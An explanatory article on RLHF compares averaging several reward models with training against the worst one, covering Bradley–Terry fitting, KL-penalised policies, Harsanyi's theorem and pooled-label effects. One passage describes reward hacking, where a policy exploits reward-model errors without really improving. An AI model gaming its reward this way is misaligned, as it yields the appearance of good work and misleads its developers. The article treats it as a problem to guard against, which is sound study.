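# Averaging reward models or training against the worst one: how to combine sources that disagree about human values

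## Reward models, preference sources and two ways to combine them

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a number, how good people would find the response. Developers use reward models to train large language models. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

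A developer may well have several reward models, fitted to different groups of people, datasets or AI judges, and these models will sometimes score the same response very differently. Training needs a single objective, so the developer needs a rule for combining the scores. Two simple rules are to average the scores or to use the lowest one.

RLHF, which became widely known through ChatGPT, is now only one part of the training a language model receives after its initial training on text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, current version September 2026) treats it as one component alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Several recent systems also merge specialist models into one at the end (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra). Reward models fitted to human choices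 still guide much of the training on qualities that can't be checked automatically, such as tone, format, and the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

### From choices to scores

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so the raw data are comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. The example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. The prompt asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The annotator preferred the second answer. The dataset contains the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l.

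The usual bridge from such choices to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person choosing y1 over y2 depends on the two scores like this:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = exp(r(x, y1)) / [exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2))] = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%, and a four-point lead raises it to about 98%. Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset. In practice, the developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces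 its output layer with one that produces a single number.

Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding seven to every score for a given prompt changes no predicted choice, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same trained system. The arbitrary zero is therefore harmless with one reward model, but it might cause problems with two, because any rule that compares one source's score with another's depends on their zeros matching.

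### From scores to behaviour

The system being trained is a policy, written π(y | x), which is a probability distribution over responses y to each prompt x. Pushing its average reward as high as possible tends to go wrong, because a reward model is accurate only on responses roughly like those it learned from. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy that drifts far from its starting point can gain reward from the reward model's mistakes without really improving, a problem known as reward hacking.

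The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving. For each prompt, training maximises

(average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it stood before this stage. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts weight on responses that were improbable under π_ref. It also depends on the order of the two: KL(π_ref ‖ π) is in general a different number. The coefficient β is the exchange rate between reward and movement. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point and a small one leaves more room to chase reward. Besides keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate, the penalty preserves some variety in the answers, which Rafailov and colleagues count as a reason for having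 it.

This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π_opt, is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β), and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this formula into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π_opt, so the objective is highest there.

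The solution multiplies the reference policy's odds of y1 against y2 by exp((r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))/β). If y1 scores two points higher, its odds rise by a factor of about 7.4 when β is 1, but only about 1.2 when β is 10. Training therefore shifts probability towards the top-scoring response, more strongly when β is smaller, without making the policy always choose it. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero.

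Some developers skip the explicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that the reward equals β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that cancels in every comparison, and trained the policy directly on people's choices. The policy still implies a reward function, so the problem of conflicting sources remains.

### Several sources, two rules

The usual method pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward model to them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, object that this assumes a single true reward function behind all the choices. If the data come from people with different preferences, pooling is already a way of aggregating those preferences, and an opaque or flawed one.

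Suppose 60% of the recorded choices favour y1 over y2. The fitted lead for y1 is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. That is the right answer if every annotator wavers and picks y1 six times in ten, but the lead is the same if six annotators in ten always pick y1 and the other four always pick y2. Nobody can tell from the fitted score whether the annotators were individually unsure or disagreed with each other.

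Modelling the sources separately keeps that information. A preference source is any person, group, dataset or judge model whose preferences the developer models separately. With K sources, there are K reward models, r_1 to r_K, and K weights, w_1 to w_K. The weights are non-negative, sum to one and set how much each source counts.

This information then has to be combined by some rule, and the choice of rule can change the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an election with 23 voters and three candidates in which three well-known voting methods each pick a different winner from the same ballots. Reward models provide more information than ballots, since scores have sizes as well as an order, but someone still has to choose a rule.

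Averaging gives each response the weighted mean of the sources' scores, w_1 r_1(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y), and trains the policy on the result. Worst-model training scores each response, or the policy as a whole, by the lowest value that any of the K models gives it, and trains the policy to maximize that value. The choice between scoring individual responses and scoring the whole policy has its own consequences. The minimum does not depend on the weights, so a source with a weight of 1% can determine it as easily as one with 90%.

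Machine-learning papers mostly use other names for these two methods. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) call them "mean aggregation" and "worst-case optimization" in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a broader version of the worst-case rule. The developer defines a set of plausible reward models around the learned one and judges a policy by the lowest reward any of them gives it.

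### Where the words come from

"Barycentre" and "pricing" are at home in insurance and finance, where people have faced a similar choice. A barycentre is a centre of mass. For weighted points on a plane, it is the spot with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to all of them, and the mathematician Maurice Fréchet used that property to define a mean for objects that one cannot simply add up and divide. Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos (2022), in *Convex Risk Measures for the Aggregation of Multiple Information Sources*, apply the idea to an insurer whose experts hand in different probability models, μ_1 to μ_n, of the same risk. The aggregate model is the μ that minimises

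w_1 d²(μ, μ_1) + … + w_n d²(μ, μ_n)

where d is a distance between probability distributions. The weights reflect how credible each expert is, and they are equal if nobody knows. Put reward scores in place of the distributions and ordinary distance in place of d, and the minimiser is the plain weighted mean. That is the sense in which an average of reward models is a barycentre, though other distances give other barycentres.

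An insurer has to set a premium before anyone knows which model of the claims is right. *A decomposition of general premium principles into risk and deviation* (2020) sets out one cautious method, which is to collect the plausible models and base the premium on the worst case among them. *Superreplication under Model Uncertainty in Discrete Time* (2013) studies a stricter approach from finance, in which the cost of a contract is the cost of covering its payout under every model in a collection. Standard practice would calibrate a single model and rely on it. Training an AI against the worst reward model is the same operation as the insurer's, except that the worst model is the one with the lowest reward rather than the highest losses.

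Miao and Pesenti (2026) use the two words together in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, which considers insurers who may not let protected characteristics such as gender or ethnicity influence a price. For each characteristic, they find the probability distribution closest to the real one under which the price is not sensitive to that characteristic. They then use KL divergence to merge these distributions into a "constrained barycentre pricing measure".

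Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos assume that the risk has a true distribution, unknown to the insurer, and that every expert's model approximates it. Data on claims can in principle show which model came closest. It is far from clear that the same holds for models of what people value, so the borrowed vocabulary may not fit them.

### Two reasons why reward models disagree

Reward models can disagree because they are imperfect measurements of one target. Hahami and colleagues take this view, treating a response's reward as something the developer is unsure of and the spread of scores across a set of reward models as an indication of how unsure to be. In their example, eight of ten models give a suspect response a high reward and two flag it. The two may have detected a flaw that the other eight miss, in which case training on the high average would reinforce the flaw.

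They can also disagree because each accurately measures people who want different things. Suppose the same ten numbers came from ten communities, each modelled without error, and eight liked the response while two objected to it. There would be no true score for the two dissenters to be closer to, so any argument for siding with them would have to be about fairness or harm rather than catching errors.

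Statisticians model disagreement between annotators either as error or as information about what they value. Liu and colleagues describe a common variant of the Bradley–Terry formula in which all annotators share one reward function and differ only in reliability, so that annotator j prefers y1 to y2 with probability σ(b_j (r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))). An annotator with b_j near zero chooses almost at random, and one with a large b_j almost always picks the response with the higher reward. In this model, disagreement can only be error. Personalised reward models give each annotator or group a separate reward function, so disagreement can reflect different values. Liu and colleagues see the central difficulty as deciding, before fitting any model, whether to estimate an average utility, a subgroup's, an individual's or some robust aggregate.

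In principle, more data should help tell the two situations apart. If the models are noisy estimates of one target, more and better comparisons should bring them closer together, but if people really do differ, more comparisons will only make the difference clearer. The study of voting has a similar divide. Conitzer and colleagues point to work on "epistemic democracy", which suggests that input from many people gives more accurate answers to factual questions, but that argument applies only when there is a correct answer for the votes to converge on.

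Real feedback mixes mistakes with differences in taste, sometimes within a single comparison. An annotator who preferred the answer "Jacob Zuma" would have been careless or misinformed. But annotators can reasonably differ over whether the Ramaphosa answer's advice to check a recent source is a courtesy or padding. The score for that answer combines both judgements in one number.

### The running example

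The example used from here on has two sources, A and B, and three possible responses to one prompt. The prompt could be one from Lambert, in which a user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. Response y1 is blunt, y2 is warm, and y3 is a mixture. The scores are invented.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Source B | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Each source has a weight of one half unless stated otherwise. For now, a point from A also counts as much as a point from B, though the Bradley–Terry formula does not guarantee this. The scores in the table could come from two reward models fitted to the same annotators, at least one of which has learned something wrong, or from faithful models of two groups of users who like to be spoken to differently. Which of the three responses should training make more likely, and should the answer be the same in both cases?

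## The case for averaging

With equal weights, y1 in the running example has an average score of 5, while y2 and y3 each average 4. Training on the average therefore favours y1, the blunt response, even though source B scores it at zero. A's score of ten for y1 outweighs B's eight for y2, and averaging does not reward y3 for being the only response that neither source scores at zero.

The two main arguments for accepting this result come from welfare economics and from a short calculation about uncertainty. Both concern averages of reward scores. But a developer can also average the policies trained on those scores, in more than one way, or the networks themselves, and these methods give different results.

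### Averaging rewards multiplies policies

Suppose the developer trains a separate policy π_i on each source's reward model, always with the same reference policy and the same β. Each of these policies has the form π_ref exp(r_i/β)/Z_i. Now raise each one to the power of its source's weight and multiply:

π_1^w_1 × … × π_K^w_K = π_ref exp((w_1 r_1 + … + w_K r_K)/β) / (Z_1^w_1 × … × Z_K^w_K)

The reference policy appears only once on the right because the weights sum to one, and the denominator is the same for every response. The product is a weighted geometric mean of the policies. Rescaling it so that its probabilities sum to one gives exactly the policy that training on the average reward would produce.

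This geometric mean is also a barycentre. Call it π_G, and let c be the sum of the unscaled product over all responses. Then for any candidate policy π,

w_1 KL(π ‖ π_1) + … + w_K KL(π ‖ π_K) = KL(π ‖ π_G) − log c

Only the first term on the right depends on π, and it is zero when π = π_G. The policy trained on the average reward therefore has the smallest weighted total divergence to the sources' policies, as long as the candidate policy is the divergence's first argument.

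If the sources come first in each KL term, the policy that minimises w_1 KL(π_1 ‖ π) + … + w_K KL(π_K ‖ π) is instead the plain mixture w_1 π_1 + … + w_K π_K. Both results are classical, and Vecer (2026) gives short proofs of them in *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility*. A developer could run the mixture by picking source i with probability w_i for each prompt and answering with π_i.

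Here are the policies for the running example, with β = 2 and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the probability:

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 94.6% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Trained on B | 1.6% | 86.7% | 11.7% |
| Geometric mean | 45.2% | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| Plain mixture | 48.1% | 43.7% | 8.2% |

The geometric mean gives y3 more than twice the probability that either source's own policy gives it. KL(π ‖ π_i) is large when π often produces something that source i's policy almost never would, so its minimiser favours responses that every source's policy has some real chance of producing. KL(π_i ‖ π) is large when π rarely produces something that source i's policy often does, so the mixture keeps both sources' favourites and gives the compromise little probability. The mixture has a slightly higher average reward (4.48 against 4.45), but it is further from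 the reference policy, so its value after the KL penalty is 4.12, compared with 4.39 for the geometric mean.

The identity depends on that penalty. Without it, A's policy would always answer y1 and B's would always answer y2, even if both sources had scored y3 at 7. That score would have given y3 the highest average, but nobody could have discovered this from the two policies. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove more generally that, with an unsuitable penalty, no method of combining the policies can guarantee a result close to the best policy for the average reward.

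They also use this product in practice, running the separately trained models side by side and multiplying their probabilities for each next token (a word or part of one), so a user can change the weights without retraining. In one experiment they combined a model tuned for coding with one tuned for safety and one tuned for general answer quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test, against 41.7 for the coding model alone, and its toxicity score fell from 5 to 0.58. With equal weights the coding score was only 22, lower than any of the three models achieved alone. The identity does not strictly apply to that experiment, since the models differed in size and did not share a reference policy. Multiplying token by token also only approximates multiplying the probabilities of whole responses.

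The same algebra works for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Each step is a Gaussian distribution, and a product of Gaussians, once rescaled, is another Gaussian. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) uses this to derive an explicit mean and variance for the combined step.

### Averaging by distance, and averaging networks

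Unlike either KL barycentre, the Wasserstein barycentre takes account of how similar two responses are, because the Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For distributions on a line, averaging their matching quantiles (the median, the 90th percentile and so on) gives the barycentre. *Wasserstein Policy Learning for Distributional Outcomes* (Huang, Leung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of a population has an outcome fixed at 0 and the other half has an outcome fixed at 2. The barycentre puts all the probability at 1, whereas a mixture would leave half at 0 and half at 2.

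Suppose the three responses lie on a line from blunt to warm, with y3 halfway. Averaging the quantiles of the two trained policies then puts about 81% of the probability on y3. Most of the rest falls between the responses, at points that correspond to no response. Only this barycentre makes y3 the most likely response. But it requires a meaningful distance between any two responses, and it is usually hard to compute in more than one dimension. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) give the difficulty of computing it as their reason for using the KL barycentre instead in *ScoreFusion*, a method for merging image generators.

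A shortcut that takes less compute is to average the networks' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. (Engineers also call these numbers weights, but they are unrelated to the w_i.) The method, known as "rewarded soups", fine-tunes one copy of a model for each source, then takes the weighted mean of each parameter across the copies. The resulting single model takes no more compute to run than any one of the copies.

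Shi and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, averaging parameters does not always give the policy that is best for the average reward. They give an example in which a component of a language model multiplies two matrices, so flipping the sign of both leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If only one of two copies has the flipped signs, averaging them can cancel the matrices out and ruin the merged model. Copies that differ only in a final linear layer avoid this problem, and their parameter average equals the geometric mean exactly. *ScoreFusion* similarly notes that merging image models approximates averaging their outputs only if their parameters are close together.

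Shi and colleagues trained models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, then combined them with equal weights. Multiplying the models' probabilities gave 12.8% more reward overall than averaging their parameters. Retraining on the averaged rewards did even better when the trade-off was between harmlessness and humour, but it requires a new training run for every set of weights.

### Harsanyi's theorem

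None of this explains why anyone should want to maximise the average reward. The best-known argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered rankings of lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A policy is a lottery over responses, so the argument carries over directly. As Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets it out, it has three premises:

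1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries from better to worse obeys expected utility theory: outcomes have utilities, and a lottery is as good as the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The overall ranking of lotteries, from an impartial point of view, obeys expected utility theory too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle.

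Overall value is therefore a weighted sum of the individual utilities, a_1 U_1 + … + a_n U_n, with positive weights, plus a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives each of them the fruit they like and tails gives them both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has a 50% chance of the fruit they like in either toss, so by the third premise the tosses are equally good. By the second premise, the value of a toss is the average value of its two outcomes. If two coconuts have a value of zero, then half the value of pleasing both people equals half the value of pleasing only Ann plus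 half the value of pleasing only Bob. The value of pleasing both is therefore the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob. When only Ann's fruit varies, the third premise makes overall value depend on her utility, and her weight is the amount overall value changes per unit of that utility.

The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob, an assumption Harsanyi did not state in 1955. Without it, a weighted sum still follows, but the weights may not be unique.

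People often break the first premise in experiments on choice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version avoids much of this problem because it concerns what is better for a person, which may not be what they would choose. Reward models satisfy the premise automatically, because the value a source assigns to a policy is defined as the average of the source's scores for it, but the premise may not hold for the people whose values the model represents.

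One objection to the second premise concerns fairness. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) traces it to the economist Peter Diamond in 1967. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney, and it would be equally good for either to receive it. Expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the kidney to one of them outright, but most people think the toss is fairer. A common reply is that the descriptions of the outcomes left something out. Losing a fair toss differs from never having had a chance, and if the outcomes include that difference, the toss can be better without violating any axiom. This reply works, but it makes the premise less demanding than it first appeared, because almost any preference for fairness could be written into the outcomes.

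The third premise is harder to defend when people hold different beliefs. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, show that the three premises generally contradict each other if two people differ both in their utilities and in the probabilities they assign to events. If they differ in only one of these, the premises lead to an average of that one. A defender of averaging can reply that a policy's probabilities are known and the same for every source, but the scores may already reflect different beliefs. A and B might both want the panicking user to give a good presentation, but A might expect blunt advice to sharpen the talk while B expects it to make the panic worse. Their scores would then mix values with predictions, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify averaging predictions mixed into scores this way.

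Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but dispute its interpretation. The theorem's utilities represent each person's ranking of lotteries and need not measure how well off that person is. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with ten units and one with none have a total of about 3.2. The sum of utilities favours the equal outcome, although total well-being is ten in both cases. Harsanyi's sum would then give priority to the worse off, whereas utilitarianism maximises total well-being.

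One answer is that a certain amount of well-being is exactly as good for a person as an even chance of double that amount or nothing, which would make utility match well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede that this looks implausible at first. Greaves argues instead that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so there was no earlier quantity for Harsanyi to get wrong. If she is right, the dispute is largely about words.

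Her answer leaves another problem for reward models. Harsanyi's utilities come from rankings of lotteries, but Bradley–Terry scores come from how consistently people choose between two definite responses. Someone who always picks the warm answer may care only slightly about the difference. The theorem therefore supports a weighted sum of the right utilities, but it doesn't show that reward scores are those utilities. It also doesn't determine the weights. Setting them equal requires a way to compare one person's units with another's, which neither the theorem nor a set of choices provides.

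### When the true reward is uncertain

The second argument needs much less machinery. Suppose the developer believes that exactly one of the K reward models is right, and that model i is right with probability w_i. The expected value of a policy, before the KL penalty, is

Σ_i w_i Σ_y π(y | x) r_i(x, y) = Σ_y π(y | x) [Σ_i w_i r_i(x, y)]

The two sides contain the same terms in a different order. The bracket on the right is the average reward, and the KL penalty does not depend on the reward. The best policy therefore depends only on the mean reward under the developer's beliefs. Two developers with the same mean reward should train the same system, even if their uncertainties are very different. This also holds for a continuous distribution over reward functions.

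Harsanyi used similar arithmetic in 1953 for a moral argument, which Mongin and Pivato also discuss. He imagined an observer choosing between societies, who would have an equal chance of being any person in the chosen society. An observer who maximises expected utility will choose the society with the highest average utility. In this argument, the probability of being a particular person replaces the probability that a model is correct.

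This argument treats y2, with scores of 0 and 8, as equal to y3, with two scores of 4. A critic might say that B's zero for y1, or A's zero for y2, could stand for a terrible outcome that a cautious developer should avoid. The standard reply is that a terrible outcome should get a terrible score. If y1 would seriously harm B's users, B's score for it should be −100 rather than 0, and the average would then reject it. I find that reply hard to fault in principle, but it depends on scores that reflect how severe a harm is, and Bradley–Terry scores do this poorly. A source that scores one response ten points above another already picks it more than 99.99% of the time, so a lead of a hundred points would produce practically the same choices.

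Adding a constant to all of one source's scores does not change its choices, so many sets of scores are consistent with the same choices. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the sources' scores (plus a constant) ranks the responses the same way for all of those sets.

### What pooled labels add up to

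Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons, but this does not produce the average of their rewards. Suppose A and B contribute equal numbers of comparisons between y1 and y2. A picks y1 almost every time and B picks y2 almost every time, so y1 wins about 50.01% of the pooled comparisons. The fitted lead for y1 is less than a thousandth of a point, although its lead in average reward is a full point. A's preference is stronger than B's, but the pooled comparisons barely reflect the difference because both already pick their preferred answer almost every time.

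Pooling can also reverse the ranking of two options. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% prefer an option by one point and 30% strongly oppose it. If the opponents' margin is ten points, the option's average score is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. But the mild supporters choose it 73% of the time and the opponents almost never do, so it wins about 51% of comparisons. The pooled model therefore gives it a positive score, and would do so however strongly the opponents felt.

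Aouad and colleagues show that when the differences between responses follow a Gaussian distribution, the pooled model's fitted preferences point in the same direction as a weighted mean of the users' preferences. Each user's weight is their average value of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first response. This gives undecided users far more influence than users with firm views. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone who is completely undecided between two responses, but only about 0.018 for someone with a four-point preference, who chooses the same response 98% of the time.

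Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already identified Borda count as the voting rule behind pooled training. Here, it ranks each response by the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative, so the ranking depends on which alternatives the developer included.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses in which raising the third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher. In another of their examples, one group strongly wants long summaries, a second strongly wants short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but Borda count ranks medium first.

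They found the same sensitivity in real opinion data. Using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, they estimated how much each political group liked each possible answer and varied how often each answer appeared as an alternative. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. The survey questions were not about chatbot responses, so these figures are little help in estimating how often the problem affects RLHF, but they show that it can occur without contrived preferences.

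More data of the same kind would not help, because pooled choices look the same whether people disagree or are unsure. If everybody had the same slight preference for the option, the result would also be the 51% in the example above, but the average reward would be positive rather than −2.3. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, nobody can learn how options rank by average reward without some information about who gave which label.

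Aouad and colleagues get round this by assuming that individual scores are spread symmetrically around their average. The option most people prefer then also has the higher average score, so it is enough to predict the majority's choice and ignore the size of the majority. Their sign estimator does this by replacing the usual training loss with one that counts only whether each prediction was right. They tested it on simulated users built to resemble real people, without imposing the symmetry assumption. Its disagreement with the population's average preferences was 8%, compared with 12% for standard training, and the angle between the estimated and true preferences fell from 63° to 41°. The estimator would still fail in the 70–30 example, where opinion is lopsided and the majority prefers the option with the lower average score.

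The other way is to collect more information about annotators. Even pairs of labels known to come from the same person allow an approximate correction, because they reveal how much people differ. If every type of user labels every comparison, Shirali and colleagues have a method that converges on the policy for the average reward as the data grow. It keeps only the comparisons on which all the types agree. For two sources, the odds that they agree on y1 rather than y2 are

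[σ(d_A) σ(d_B)] / [σ(−d_A) σ(−d_B)] = exp(d_A + d_B)

where d_A and d_B are the leads that A and B give to y1. The logarithm of these odds is twice the average lead, which is the quantity the developer wants. Multiplying the sources' odds recovers the average reward here for the same reason that multiplying their policies did earlier.

The drawback is that this method discards data. In the running example, A and B would agree about y1 and y2 in only one comparison out of roughly 2,600. Shirali and colleagues also prove that with more than three types of user, any method of this kind that converges on the right policy must discard every comparison with a disagreement.

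The researchers tested the method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, using a public dataset of chatbot conversations. They replaced the original labels with those of three artificial user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained in the standard way on anonymous labels agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test comparisons, and a policy trained directly on those labels agreed on 67.4%. The new method raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. But the researchers drew fresh labels for each comparison until all three types agreed, and the test did not account for the discarded data. With real annotators, the expense of collecting that data could easily outweigh a gain of about four percentage points.

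In practice, they suggest fitting a separate reward model to each type of user, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the whole dataset before training. This uses every comparison, including those on which people disagree, but the developer has to train and store a model for each type and know which type each annotator belongs to.

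## The case for the worst-case model

Averaging lets a high score from one source make up for a zero from another. A developer who doesn't want that can train on the lowest score instead, but the best policy then depends on whether they take the minimum for each response or once for the policy as a whole. In the running example, the best policy always gives the compromise y3 with the per-response minimum and never gives it with the policy-level minimum.

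### One minimum per response or one per policy

The response-level minimum gives each response the lowest score it gets from any source, min_i r_i(x, y), and training then proceeds as usual. In the example, y1 and y2 both score 0 and y3 scores 4. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy always answers y3 and has a value of 4.

Policy-level max-min works out each source's average score for the whole policy before taking the minimum. Write v_i(π) for the average of source i's scores over the responses that π gives. The developer looks for the policy with the highest value of

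min_i v_i(π)

Suppose the policy answers y1 with probability p and y2 the rest of the time. The average score is 10p under A and 8(1 − p) under B. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 4/9. Both averages are then 40/9, or about 4.44. Moving probability to y3 would not help, because y3 scores only 4 under each source.

For any policy, the response-level value never exceeds the policy-level value. The lowest score for a response is at most r_i(x, y), whichever source i is, so the average of the lowest scores is at most v_i(π). That holds for every source, including the one with the lowest average:

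average over y of min_i r_i(x, y) ≤ min_i v_i(π)

For the mixture of y1 and y2, the left side is 0 and the right side is 4.44. The two sides are equal if the same source gives the lowest score to every response the policy uses. The two rules also give the same result on a single prompt if the policy must always answer it the same way, since there is nothing to average. A chatbot that always outputs its top-ranked answer would therefore not benefit from the mixture.

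*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) takes an intermediate approach, averaging each group's reward over all prompts before taking the minimum across groups. A developer could instead take the minimum for each prompt and average those. Suppose a policy scores 10 with source A and 0 with source B on one prompt, and the reverse on another. Each source's average is 5, so the first method gives 5, while the second gives 0 because the minimum on each prompt is 0. Averaging over prompts first lets a source's gains on some prompts make up for its losses on others.

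Research on robust decision-making describes this difference with the term "rectangular". When an agent must act well under every reward function in a set, the set is rectangular if an opponent can choose the reward in each situation, or for each action, without regard to the others. The response-level minimum assumes a rectangular set, because it treats the scores (0, 0, 4) as a possible reward function even though neither A nor B has those scores. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) argues that people assume rectangular sets only because they make the computation tractable, and that the resulting policies can be far too cautious. Its example is a self-driving car that guards against so many combinations of bad rewards that it never approaches its destination.

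### The worst case is an average with special weights

The lowest of several numbers is also their lowest possible weighted average, which puts all the weight on the smallest. Policy-level max-min is therefore a game in which the developer picks a policy π to raise w_1 v_1(π) + … + w_K v_K(π), and an opponent picks the weights w to lower it. The developer moves first. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the order makes no difference if there are finitely many sources and the policy can be any probability distribution over responses:

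max_π min_w Σ_i w_i v_i(π) = min_w max_π Σ_i w_i v_i(π)

On the right, the opponent moves first by choosing the weights, and the developer responds with the best policy for that weighted average. The opponent therefore chooses the worst-case weights, which make the best policy's average as low as possible. The max-min policy is an optimal policy for the average at those weights.

If A has weight w in the example, the three responses average 10w, 8(1 − w) and 4. The highest of these is smallest when w = 4/9, where y1 and y2 tie at 40/9, so the worst-case weights are 4/9 for A and 5/9 for B. Because of the tie, always answering y1 maximises the average under these weights, even though y1 scores 0 under B. Without a KL penalty, knowing the worst-case weights is therefore not enough to find the max-min policy.

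The KL penalty removes the tie, because for any weights there is now exactly one best policy. As with a single reward model, its value after the penalty is β log Z, so the opponent chooses the weights that minimise

β × average over prompts x of log [ Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(Σ_i w_i r_i(x, y)/β) ]

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) derive this expression in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, for a method that chooses a response a few words at a time. The expression is convex in the weights, so a search that moves steadily downhill will find the minimum, and it has only one unknown per source. They also show that every source with a positive weight gets the same average score. A source gets a weight of zero only if its average score is already at least that high.

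In the example, with β = 2 and the same reference policy as before, A's worst-case weight is (8 + β log 0.8)/18, or about 0.42, and B's is about 0.58. The weights approach 4/9 and 5/9 as β shrinks. The three rules then give these policies:

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 45.2% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 5.61 | 3.29 |
| Policy-level max-min | 31.7% | 39.6% | 28.7% | 4.32 | 4.32 |
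| Response-level minimum | 10.7% | 10.7% | 78.7% | 4.21 | 4.00 |

Moving from equal weights to max-min lowers A's score by 1.30 points and raises B's by 1.03. The response-level minimum is worse for both sources than max-min.

Policy-level max-min is therefore a way of choosing the weights for an average. With the KL penalty, averaging the two sources with weights of 0.42 and 0.58 would produce exactly the same policy. Like any policy trained on an average, it would be a geometric mean of the policies trained on each source alone. The remaining dispute is over where the weights should come from. Defenders of averaging set them in advance, according to how many people a source represents or how credible it is. Max-min derives them from the scores, so they change whenever the scores, the prompts or the available responses change.

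Max-min also breaks the second of Harsanyi's premises, that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory. Under that theory, a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either. Max-min gives y1 and y2 each a value of 0, but gives a mixture of them a value of up to 4.44.

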